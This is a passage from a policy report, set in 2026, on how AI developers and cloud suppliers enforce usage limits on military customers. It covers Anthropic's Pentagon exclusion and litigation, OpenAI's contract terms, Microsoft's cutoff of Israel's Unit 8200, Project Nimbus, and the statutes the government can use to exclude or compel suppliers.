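Industry objected, and in June GSA proposed a much milder version. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the new licence covers only the work described in each contract and the commercially available features needed for it. The revision also sets separate obligations for developers, hosts, integrators and the firms that deliver the finished product. Companies commenting together on a draft rule won more from GSA than Anthropic had won alone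 from the Pentagon, though GSA was also easier to persuade because it was not planning military operations.

### Whether "lawful" adds anything to the law

Tillipman thinks a supplier gains a little from a contractual promise of lawful use, even though the government must obey the law anyway. OpenAI could not normally sue the government for violating somebody else's constitutional rights. But if the government has promised OpenAI to respect those rights, a violation is also a breach of contract, and OpenAI could seek a remedy or end the agreement.

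OpenAI claims another advantage for its contract, which it says refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today", so the current standards would still apply if the government later relaxed them. That would be a real restriction, but Tillipman thinks the published extracts give OpenAI's claim only limited support. The extracts cite the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons by its date, 25 January 2023, which suggests that the parties meant that version, though she says only the unpublished language could confirm this or rule it out.

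A bigger difficulty is who decides what is lawful at the time. Tillipman writes that the government is "the first and often only interpreter in the moment", while a supplier's objection goes to a dispute process that may take months or years. The word "intentionally" in OpenAI's amendment gives the government more discretion. If an analyst used the model to study a foreign network and the model also produced profiles of Americans, the Pentagon could argue that nobody intended to monitor them.

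A contract limit defined by law adds very little on weapons, because there is little law to refer to. Warren notes that no statute prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons. The main rule is the Pentagon's own 2023 directive, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Unless OpenAI's contract freezes the current version, the Pentagon can change the limit by rewriting the directive.

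OpenAI relies more on running its model only in the cloud. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the weapon itself. This is persuasive for a drone that must keep working when the enemy jams its signal, but less so for a weapon with a dependable connection to a data centre.

OpenAI's amendment probably adds some protection against surveillance. According to Warren, the Pentagon regularly buys large commercial datasets that include Americans' personal data. The amendment's ban on deliberate tracking with such data would rule out some uses that government lawyers might otherwise approve. Tillipman is more doubtful because the ban opens with the words "Consistent with applicable laws", which she reads as leaving its interpretation to the government. The exclusion of the intelligence agencies is clearer because it depends on who is using the model rather than why, so nobody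 has to define surveillance to recognise a breach.

The "any lawful use" clause substantially affects the supplier, which loses its contractual ground for objecting to a use that is legal only because the law has not caught up with the technology. Hegseth wanted that ground removed, and Anthropic's argument about surveillance depended on keeping it.

It is unclear from the published terms whether OpenAI's control of its filters or the Pentagon's right to all lawful uses prevails if a filter blocks a lawful request. Tillipman reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions", and that he hoped having the best models would keep the government willing to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". He did not appear to be counting on the contract to settle such a conflict.

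### Whether limits matter when nobody can check them

The Pentagon's public fight against the two limits suggests that officials expected them to have some effect. The California court found that Anthropic could neither see nor technically prevent a breach, which makes its usage policy look like a very weak constraint. The Pentagon could have signed the limits and then ignored them, and Anthropic might never have known. Even so, a government lawyer may advise against a use that a contract prohibits, and an integrator may refuse to build a tool that would put it in breach. The Pentagon may also have been concerned about precedent, since other developers would have asked for whatever Anthropic got.

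Litigation has done little so far to enforce contractual limits on how governments use models. Anthropic's lawsuits concern the government's punishment of the company, not a breach of its usage policy. A developer that sued over a breach would need evidence from a classified network. Lawsuits have done more to make contracts public. The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages through its case, but many are heavily redacted. Biddle found that the government had blacked out all the text of the section on testing and refining models for national security in OpenAI's contract for classified networks.

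Public pressure changed the text of OpenAI's military contract sooner than any court could have. After OpenAI announced the agreement, users protested by downloading Claude, which rose to first place in Apple's App Store, and hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position. The Decoder reports that OpenAI published the details of its contract under this pressure. The new surveillance terms followed within days, and Altman conceded that the original deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". The protest worked because it concerned wording that OpenAI had made public, and publicity is much less help against a use that stays secret.

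Employees have less influence than they once did. In 2018 protests by Google's staff led the company to give up its work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. This year Google signed its classified agreement despite opposition from employees and told them that it "proudly" works with the military. Fortune points out that Google could now argue that its competitors had accepted the same language and that refusing it carried legal and business risks. Anthropic's experience had made those risks credible.

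Competition further weakens written limits. Altman predicted that at least one rival, probably xAI, would tell the Pentagon "We'll do whatever you want." An article in Lawfare concludes that Anthropic's position cannot constrain the government, which will buy unrestricted AI elsewhere, and that only legislation can outlast a change of supplier or president. The Pentagon could indeed buy elsewhere, but the article doesn't address how good the replacement would be. A statute would apply to every supplier's model. Someone would still need to check classified uses, but congressional committees and inspectors general have legal powers, which Anthropic never had, to ask for information about them.

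## How cloud companies have enforced terms of use on militaries

Anthropic could not see whether the Pentagon was respecting its limits on surveillance and weapons, so it never had a breach to act on. Microsoft, by contrast, concluded in September 2025 that Israel's Ministry of Defense was violating its cloud terms, and switched off some of the services involved. Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* reports that the Guardian called this the first known case of an American technology company withdrawing services from the Israeli military since the war in Gaza began. The case is a good test of whether a supplier can hold a military to its terms, because Microsoft ran the service itself and had a clear rule against the use.

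### The investigation of Unit 8200

Unit 8200 is Israel's signals intelligence unit, similar in function to the US National Security Agency. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian and two partner outlets reported that it was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* drew on interviews with eleven people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, and on internal Microsoft documents leaked to the Guardian.

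The project began in late 2021, when the commander of Unit 8200, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Engineers from Microsoft and the unit then built a separate area within Azure. The unit's own servers had held the calls of tens of thousands of people it considered suspects, and it now aimed to store "a million calls an hour". By July 2025 Microsoft's data centres in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, or about 200 million hours of audio, although the documents do not show how much of it belonged to Unit 8200. Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan airstrikes in Gaza. Several sources said the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

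Microsoft replied that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity, that Nadella had attended only ten minutes of the meeting, and that it had not known of any surveillance of civilians. The Israeli military said Microsoft had not worked with it on storing or processing data. The military's denial is hard to reconcile with what Microsoft found a few weeks later.

Microsoft had already investigated in May 2025, after complaints from employees and the public. It interviewed dozens of staff and found no evidence that the ministry had broken the company's terms of use. Microsoft (2025) acknowledged that it could not see how customers used software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds. Neither limit applied to Azure, which ran on Microsoft's own machines.

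For the second review, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling, which did not look at the stored files either. The investigators used Microsoft's financial statements, internal documents and messages. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company does not open customers' content in this kind of inquiry. He thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments to customers. Microsoft could still see how much storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands and which AI services it had bought. Those records were enough for Microsoft to act on once journalists had reported what the storage was for.

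Some Microsoft staff may have known sooner. One intelligence source told +972 that the company's Israeli managers could easily have guessed, since the unit had told them it was running out of room for audio files. IHRB, a think tank on business and human rights, argues in *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026) that the first review cleared Microsoft partly because the best-informed people told the reviewers the least. If so, headquarters relied for its knowledge of a military customer on a local sales office that had reasons to keep that customer happy.

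### What Microsoft switched off

On 25 September Microsoft disabled specific subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services. It continued its cybersecurity work for Israel, and the ministry kept buying software, Azure services and AI translation. According to *Microsoft Reduces Israel's Access to Cloud and AI Products*, an Associated Press story published by SecurityWeek, Microsoft would not name the unit or explain how it would stop the military from moving the same work to the hundreds of other Azure subscriptions the military held. Hossam Nasr, whom Microsoft had fired after protests, called the decision an unprecedented win but said most of the contract remained intact.

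The cut-off probably had little effect on the surveillance itself. Military officials told Fabian, in *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services after storing surveillance data*, that the unit had backed up its data before it lost access. Another official told the Associated Press that there was "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the military. Officials would probably say this regardless, but the unit did have seven weeks to prepare between the press reports and the cut-off. Ynet, citing the Guardian, reported that up to 8,000 terabytes had left the Dutch data centre soon after the story appeared and might be going to Amazon Web Services. Neither Amazon nor the military commented, and no one has publicly confirmed where the data went.

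Microsoft could end its own part in the surveillance programme, but nothing suggests that the programme ended. The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the one in *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025), which took the case as proof that private companies have "kill switches" they can use against state surveillance.

The consequences for both sides continued into 2026. In May, the head of Microsoft Israel left after an internal investigation, and Microsoft put the subsidiary under its French management, according to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*. Microsoft called the departure a resignation, but the staff campaign No Azure for Apartheid accused the company of covering up its actions, The National (2026) reported. Globes also reported that Israeli defence units had moved a significant part of their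 cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google, leaving Microsoft mainly with simple applications such as desktop software. The Israeli defence ministry's contract with Microsoft is due for renewal at the end of 2026, and both sides reportedly want to continue on a smaller scale.

Microsoft closed the matter in June with its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, which left the September findings unchanged. Microsoft promised closer review of national security deals before signing, further checks when the work or circumstances change, and a channel for employees to report concerns anonymously. None of these measures would let Microsoft look at what a customer stores. The Decoder criticised the company for never examining the data and for leaving out the departures in Israel. The reporting channel may be the most useful new measure, because people who knew about this breach brought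 it to light.

### Project Nimbus and the right to suspend

The Israeli government worried about losing foreign cloud services long before Microsoft acted. According to +972, a Justice Ministry opinion in 2022 warned that French and German laws on human rights in supply chains could lead to orders restricting service to Israel. Israel appears to have protected itself against this risk in Project Nimbus, the $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon have supplied its government, including the military, with cloud computing and AI since 2021.

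Google says its ordinary terms of service and acceptable use policy govern Project Nimbus, its contract with Israel. The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024) cites an Israeli government overview of the contract, according to which only "Adjusted Terms of Service" apply. The Israeli government may use any service in the suppliers' catalogues. Before Google bid, one of its lawyers warned executives that the contract would be non-negotiable and that Israel could change it unilaterally.

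According to internal Google reports, the company expected "very limited visibility" into how Israel used its software, and could not restrict what the defence ministry or the security service moved to the cloud. Customers could use the services for anything legal under the laws that applied to them, which is close to the "any lawful use" clause that the Pentagon later demanded. Israel could extend the contract for up to 23 years, and Google would have little freedom to leave. A consultancy that Google hired advised it to withhold AI tools from the Israeli military, but The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025) notes that the contract's terms made it unclear how Google could have done so.

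In October 2025 the Guardian and its partners reported an even stricter term, based on leaked Israeli Finance Ministry documents that included a final version of the contract. According to the report as republished by The Wire, Google and Amazon may not restrict Israel's use of their products, even when that use breaches the companies' terms. Android Authority reports that a company that pulled out over such a breach would face financial and legal penalties. *‘No restrictions’ and a secret ‘wink’*, published by Pearls and Irritations, reports that the companies also agreed to tip Israel off if a foreign court demanded its data.

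Both companies deny wrongdoing. Google called the accusations false and said that a request for proposals "does not reflect a final contract", but reporters say they have the final contract. Israel's Finance Ministry says the adjusted terms are confidential, so outsiders cannot settle the question. Google's public statements could also be accurate but misleading. Its acceptable use policy may well apply to Nimbus, but one of the internal reports described that policy as a rule against viruses and sexual images, and predicted that the government's requirements would prevail over Google's terms in any conflict.

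If the reported terms are right, Google and Amazon gave up the right to suspend the service but kept the technical ability. Suspending it would breach a contract under Israeli jurisdiction, and the data centres are on Israeli soil. The companies would also lose a customer from which Google alone once hoped to earn $3.3 billion over about five years, including revenue from Israeli companies using the same facilities. Neither company has shown any sign of trying to suspend the service. *Google and Amazon* (2026), from the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, complains that Amazon ignored the group's letters about Nimbus and that Google promised answers for more than a year and a half without giving any of substance. By enforcing its terms, Microsoft seems to have sent much of the ministry's business to Google and Amazon, which had apparently agreed not to enforce theirs.

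### Staff protest and Project Maven

Employees' most successful campaign against a military contract was at Google in 2018. Thousands signed a letter asking the company to stop analysing drone footage for the Pentagon under Project Maven, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired the following March. It then published AI principles that ruled out work on weapons. Google did not accuse the Pentagon of breaking any terms, and it completed the contract, which gave the Pentagon nine months to find other suppliers.

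Palantir took over much of the work on Maven, and Microsoft and Amazon later won subcontracts. The system became far more ambitious than the one Google's staff had objected to. IHRB says Palantir's current version scans satellite and drone feeds, flags possible targets and suggests weapons. The protest changed which company did the work and, for some years, restricted what Google would sell. In February 2025 Google removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from its principles.

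At Microsoft, protesters interrupted Nadella's speech at the company's annual conference in May 2025 and later entered Smith's office. More than a dozen of them were fired or arrested. IHRB argues that outside journalism, not criticism from staff, made Microsoft act. The timing supports this, since staff complaints had led only to the review that found nothing. But the journalists used documents from inside Microsoft, and some of their sources worked there. Employees who could show what a customer was doing had more influence than those who demanded that Microsoft drop the customer.

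Years of protests at Google against Nimbus have not produced a comparable result, and in April 2024 the company dismissed dozens of employees after sit-ins at its offices. Microsoft's managers may have been more receptive. They could also suspend a service under their ordinary terms, while Google's managers would have had to break the Nimbus contract, based on its reported terms.

### Several suppliers, one home government

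The Pentagon has made itself less dependent on any single cloud company by buying from four. In 2019 it awarded a contract worth up to $10 billion to Microsoft alone, then cancelled it in 2021 after Amazon sued. In December 2022 it divided the replacement, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, which compete for individual orders up to a total of $9 billion. Google had withdrawn from bidding for the earlier contract in 2018, partly because it was not sure the work would fit its new principles. It agreed to take part in the replacement, but if any one of the four companies now refuses work, the Pentagon can turn to the others.

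Existing systems are not easy to move even when companies compete for new orders, and the Pentagon still relies on Microsoft for much of its everyday software. In May 2026 it announced a $9.7 billion agreement for Microsoft products, most of which it already used (Cook, 2026, *Microsoft outage comes after Pentagon signed $9.7b software deal*). Israel's defence ministry moved much of its cloud work but likewise kept Windows and Office, despite pressure from the Finance Ministry to switch to Google's office software.

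A cloud company's own government may also force it to cut off a customer. In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, which had issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to the Swiss provider Proton. Microsoft denied ever suspending services to the court and said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the disconnection of the sanctioned official. That wording leaves open whether Microsoft or the court disconnected Khan. Either way, sanctions made it legally risky for an American company to serve him. Later that year the court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from Germany. An email account matters far less than a military cloud,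 but the case gave other foreign customers reason to doubt that a supplier's goodwill would be enough to protect them.

### From storage to models

A developer that provides hosted access to a model is in much the same position as Microsoft was. It can see how much a customer uses and which services it buys, but it may have promised not to read the customer's content. It may then recognize a breach in its records only after an outsider explains what to look for. A developer whose model runs on a classified network may not have even those records, which makes it more like a company selling software for a customer's own servers. A developer can also sign away the right to act on what it learns, as Google did with Nimbus.

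Storage, however, is much easier to replace than a leading model. Unit 8200 could copy its recordings from Microsoft's servers to another provider's, such as Amazon's, without losing anything. A customer that switches models has to test the new one and may find it worse, because it gives different answers. A developer with the best model can therefore disrupt a customer more by withdrawing it than Microsoft could by closing a storage account. It can also act faster, because the customer doesn't need time to move an archive. The developer keeps this advantage only until a rival's model is good enough for the job, and Microsoft already had rivals for the AI translation it sold to the ministry.

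Customers also differ in their power to retaliate. Israel could stop buying from Microsoft, but it had no authority over the company's other customers in the United States. The Pentagon buys mostly from American companies, and in these cases none of them suspended a service to the US military over a breach.

After Microsoft's action, Israel's defence units seem to have moved to two other American companies, on terms that reportedly forbid those companies from doing what Microsoft did. Berger had expected security agencies to respond by relying less on private companies, especially foreign ones.

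## Excluding a developer that refuses, or compelling it

Israel's defence ministry could respond to Microsoft only by taking its business elsewhere. The US government can do the same to an American developer, but it also has legal powers that an ordinary customer lacks. It can bar a company's products from its own systems and its contractors' work, and it can sometimes order a company to sell to it. Hegseth threatened Anthropic with both at one meeting in February 2026.

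### Ending the contract

The mildest sanction is to let a contract run out. An agency can decline to renew without any special reason, and the developer has no right to further work.

An agency that doesn't want to wait can terminate for convenience. Standard federal contracts let the government stop work it no longer wants, even if the supplier has done nothing wrong. The government pays for the work done and the reasonable costs of winding down, but not for the profit the supplier expected on the unfinished work. Anthropic's July 2025 agreement was an "other transaction" rather than a standard contract, so its own terms determined how either party could end it.

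A supplier that loses a contract in these ways can still bid for the next one and sell to other agencies. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic in August but accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another AI supplier. The administrative law blog Notice & Comment contrasts a wind-down through ordinary procurement channels with the rarely used statute the Pentagon invoked.

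The Pentagon's lawyers argued that ordinary procurement powers would not keep Anthropic from serving as a subcontractor. The concern is reasonable, since Claude had reached the military through other companies' products. But Lin noted that procurement rules already restrict subcontracts with companies the government has barred, and that nobody at the Pentagon had raised the concern when it decided to exclude Anthropic.

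### The two exclusion statutes

Congress passed the older exclusion law, now 10 U.S.C. 3252, in 2010 because it feared that a global technology industry left the Pentagon open to attack through its suppliers. The law lets the secretary keep a supplier out of national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, weapons or the command of forces. The secretary may use it only against the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage such a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it.

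The secretary must first consult procurement officials and find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. He must also explain this to congressional committees. Section 3252 does not give the supplier the hearing it would get before an ordinary ban on federal contracting. Lin presumed that Congress left out the hearing because it expected most targets to be foreign suppliers with no constitutional right to one.

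The newer law, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Its definition of a supply-chain risk includes the risk that "any person", not just an adversary, may "otherwise manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. The government should normally give the supplier notice and a chance to respond before excluding it, but can act first if it finds an urgent national security interest. To challenge an exclusion, a supplier must petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days of the notice (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

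Both laws concern what goes into government systems, while a ban on contractors' dealings with a supplier also covers their other business. Under the ban Hegseth announced, a company that made jet engines for the Air Force could not have used Claude even in its payroll office. Government lawyers conceded in court that no statute allowed this.

### What a priority order could require

The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 early in the Korean War, lets the government compel a company rather than exclude it. The president may require a company to accept a contract he considers necessary for national defence, and to perform it ahead of other work, if he finds the company capable. Wilful refusal is a crime, though the maximum penalty is a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. Compulsion is more severe than exclusion for a developer that wants to keep its limits on how its AI is used, because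 the developer can no longer choose to stop working for the government.

The Pentagon routinely uses priority orders to move its purchases up a supplier's queue. Such an order could require a developer to serve the military before commercial customers when computing capacity is short. The Biden administration also used the Act in 2023 to make developers report on their largest training runs. Hegseth instead wanted Claude without the limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

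It is unclear whether the government could use the Act to remove those limits from a contract. The limits were only in the contract, so Anthropic could have supplied the same model without them and done no extra engineering. The government could argue that the power to make a company accept a contract includes the power to set the contract's terms. But the Commerce Department's rules under the Act let a supplier reject an order from a buyer who won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment". Anthropic could say that its two limits were such terms, since they had applied from the start. The government could reply that the phrase means things like prices and payment dates. Anthropic seems to have the better argument under the current rules, but the government could change them.

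Forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude would be harder. A supplier may also reject an order for an item it doesn't supply or a service it doesn't perform, and a model trained to carry out requests that Claude now declines might be such an item. The government could answer that Anthropic already makes special versions for national security users. In March 2020 Trump invoked the Act to make General Motors build ventilators, which it had never sold. But GM had already arranged to build them with a specialist firm, so the case does not show whether the government can force an unwilling company to make a new product.

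Anthropic would probably also argue that forcing it to train a model differently is compelled speech. Lin held that the First Amendment protected the company's public explanations of its limits, but did not decide whether the amendment protects how a model behaves.

Even a lawful order to retrain might not get the Pentagon a model it could use. The Act exempts employment contracts, so the government could not stop Anthropic's researchers from resigning. The Pentagon would also have to trust what the remaining staff produced. Its lawyers told Lin their real worry was that Anthropic might secretly alter a future version of Claude. An order to retrain would give an unwilling company the opportunity to do so.

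### What the government did to Anthropic

In a post on 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during the phase-out at agencies such as the Pentagon. Just over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", although Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

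Many agencies acted on the president's post before anyone had made a formal finding of risk. The government's personnel office blocked Claude that day, and State Department staff were told "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The next day the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to authorise the model. The agency responsible for nuclear weapons later issued stop-work orders, and the Department of Homeland Security prepared to block Anthropic's tools at its firewall.

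The Pentagon wrote its justification afterwards. Its rules called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Instead, Emil Michael, who had been negotiating with Anthropic, wrote a four-page memo dated 2 March. Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March, relying on both statutes, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. The Pentagon's chief information officer then gave its offices 180 days to remove the company's products. Anthropic did not receive the determination itself until 19 March, according to its brief to the appeals court.

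By then Anthropic had filed two lawsuits, because only the D.C. Circuit can hear a challenge under the 2018 Act. On 26 March Lin temporarily blocked the president's order, Hegseth's ban on contractors and the section 3252 designation. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 Act. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during an armed conflict.

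The 2018 Act was enough to let the Pentagon continue excluding Anthropic. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with the company, began removing Claude and barred other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor. The D.C. Circuit did not rule on whether this was lawful until late September, after the 180 days had passed.

### Where the two courts disagreed

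Lin issued her final judgment on 27 August, finding for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She rejected only its argument that the president had exceeded his powers and its claims against agencies that had done little or nothing. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under the 2018 Act, two to one. The two decisions disagree more about why the Pentagon acted and how it treated the company than about the statutes.

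Lin read section 3252 as a law against covert acts such as hacking. She held that a company that openly insists on contract terms is not an adversary, even if its stubbornness makes the Pentagon doubt it. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with her reading of that law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the D.C. Circuit's majority, held that the 2018 Act was broader. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in the case, sets out his definitions. To "manipulate" a product can mean to arrange or control it skilfully, and to "deny" a function can mean to decline to allow it, so neither requires a bad motive. Anthropic fitted the definition because it trained restrictions into Claude, and the test was "what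 Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic's lack of a remote off switch did not change the result, because the Pentagon would need new versions of Claude and Anthropic would shape each one.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented on this point. She wrote that "manipulate" appears in a list with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so it should have a similar meaning. In her view, the Act covers "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means", not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". At the May hearing, she had said she saw no evidence of maliciousness (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026).

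Henderson also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. She wrote that, on the majority's reading, a contractor able to enforce limits the Pentagon considers unreasonable poses "not only a risk but a certainty of manipulating" the product.

Henderson's reading seems closer to the law's purpose. Software suppliers restrict what their products do all the time, and it would be odd for Congress to have treated this as a form of sabotage. Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat. The majority's reading is still possible, because Congress left the word "adversary" out of the 2018 definition and attached "maliciously" to only one of its verbs.

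The courts disagreed more directly about free speech. Lin found that Hegseth and the president had punished Anthropic for criticising the government in public. Michael's memo cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason for the higher risk, and the sanctions came a day after Dario Amodei's public refusal. The government said it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin did not believe this, partly because the two limits had been in place for two years without anyone calling them a security risk. When she asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, its lawyer would not answer yes or no.

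Katsas found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its support of AI regulation. That doesn't fully answer Lin, whose main concern was Anthropic's public criticism of the Pentagon's demand. Lin's account is more convincing on this point, because the memo's complaints included the publicity. Still, Hegseth had demanded the term before the dispute became public, so he might well have found a way to remove Claude even if Anthropic had said nothing publicly.

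Lin held that the Pentagon should have heard from Anthropic before excluding it, since nothing was urgent and the company could have corrected the memo's technical errors. The D.C. Circuit held that any mistake was harmless. The Pentagon sent Anthropic its evidence on 19 March, Anthropic replied, and Hegseth refused to reconsider on 3 June. The majority added that the need for speed justified holding the hearing after the exclusion.

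Five weeks earlier, however, the D.C. Circuit had been stricter in a case brought by Hesai, a Chinese sensor maker that the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company. The court wrote that it "cannot presume" that a chance to respond beforehand would have made no difference. Lin relied on that decision.

The judges also differed on how much to trust the Pentagon. Lin found no sign that anyone had seriously considered a milder measure. The D.C. Circuit thought Hegseth could choose "a clean break" over a slow inquiry into every use of Claude by every contractor. Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, objected that Lin had given too little weight to the operational danger of a supplier that attaches conditions. That danger is a good reason to change supplier, which Lin allowed, but a much weaker reason to bar Claude from the Treasury.

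### Which restrictions remain

In early December 2026 one of the sanctions remained in force.

| Measure | What it covered | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Order to all agencies | Any federal use of Anthropic's technology | Blocked by Lin |
| Ban on contractors' dealings | Any business between Anthropic and a military supplier | Blocked by Lin; the government concedes it had no legal basis |
| Section 3252 designation | The Pentagon's national security systems | Blocked by Lin |
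| 2018 Act exclusion | The Pentagon's information systems, including contractors' work on them | In force |
| Defense Production Act order | Supply of Claude without the two limits | Threatened only |

A defence contractor may therefore use Claude for its other business. The label keeps Anthropic's models out of work on defence contracts, according to an April description by the trade publication MeriTalk. Civilian agencies may buy Claude again but are not required to. Lin's judgment does not cover four bodies that had taken no part, including the Federal Reserve Board and the Social Security Administration. It also does not limit what the head of the federal housing regulator does as conservator of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

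Both rulings could still change. On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for a rehearing, preferably before all its judges. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's complaint that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Anthropic also argued that it had received less protection than groups the government accuses of foreign terrorism. The court had not ruled on the request when Morse assessed its chances on 20 November.

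The government had already appealed Lin's temporary order from March, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal her final judgment too.

### What refusal could cost

Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years, or at most $100 million a year. In February 2026, Anthropic put its revenue at an annual rate of $14 billion. The agreement was worth at most about 0.7% of that, so Anthropic could easily afford to lose it. A developer with annual revenue of $500 million would have risked losing up to a fifth of it.

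The wider sanctions threatened much more of Anthropic's revenue. The company told Lin's court that, if they all took effect, they would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers by 50–100%, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a $2 billion loss would be twenty times the most the agreement could bring in over a year, and about a seventh of a year's revenue at the February rate.

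The loss could be so large because many of Anthropic's commercial customers also sell to the government. More than a hundred businesses told Anthropic they were worried about the sanctions. One partner, whose contract with Anthropic was worth several million dollars a year, switched to a competitor's model for its non-defence work with the Food and Drug Administration.

These are Anthropic's own estimates, made for a lawsuit, and they assume that every sanction applies. Lin's orders blocked the broadest sanctions after less than a month. The government pointed to reports from April and June that Anthropic's revenue was growing, but Lin gave them little weight because her order was protecting the company by then. The remaining exclusion must cost Anthropic less than the full set of sanctions would have, but it is unclear how much less.

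The government's bargaining strength therefore came mostly from its influence over Anthropic's other customers. Without that influence, refusing the Pentagon would have cost a company of Anthropic's size little money. Even with it, Hegseth did not get Anthropic to drop the two limits. The threat of exclusion may work better on the next developer, which will know that the D.C. Circuit has upheld excluding a company for refusing a contract term. CCIA worries that the ruling lets the government use the 2018 Act to coerce suppliers.

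### The government's interest in Mythos

Trump wrote of Anthropic's technology, "We don't need it, we don't want it". Less than six weeks later, on 7 April, Anthropic announced a programme to use a new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity. It had already briefed senior officials at several agencies, and it later gave government partners access. On 17 April Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos. According to news reports cited in Lin's judgment, the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use the model, and NASA and the National Security Agency had begun deploying it.

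The National Security Agency is part of the Pentagon, and the exclusion under the 2018 Act was in force at the time. If the reports were right, part of the department was adopting a new Anthropic model while the department was removing the company from its systems. Lin thought such interest was inconsistent with a real fear that Anthropic would sabotage its models, and the government offered no evidence to explain it.

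A less damaging explanation is that officials could want Mythos for finding software flaws, which involves neither mass surveillance nor autonomous weapons, while still objecting to Anthropic's limits on other uses. They could also test it away from military operations. This explanation would fit the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, which did not depend on Anthropic being hostile, but it fits Michael's memo much less well, because he had called the company "a hostile party" whose models might contain hidden backdoors.

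Mythos gave the government a reason to keep talking to Anthropic, but the exclusion stayed in place. On 3 June, nearly seven weeks after the White House meeting, Hegseth refused to reconsider it. Anthropic had not made access to Mythos conditional on better treatment, and it had committed resources to securing critical software at no cost to national security customers. The government could therefore keep the exclusion and still get help from the company's newest model.

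## Who can stop or change a model after delivery

The Pentagon justified excluding Anthropic partly by claiming that the company could disable or alter Claude while the military was using it. Whether a supplier can do this depends mostly on where the model runs and who administers the machines.

### Three forms of delivery

In the simplest arrangement, the developer hosts the model and can cut the customer off or change the model overnight. The customer never holds the weights, so it has no copy to run if the service stops. It could train a smaller model to imitate the answers it has received (distillation), but developers usually forbid this.

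A cloud company can instead run the model in a government region, a group of data centres reserved for government customers. The developer gives the cloud company the weights and may have no access to the servers afterwards. Much of the developer's power then passes to the cloud company rather than the government. The cloud company can suspend the service, as Microsoft did to Israel's defence ministry. The developer may keep some power by running the filters around the model, as OpenAI says it does under its agreement with the Pentagon.

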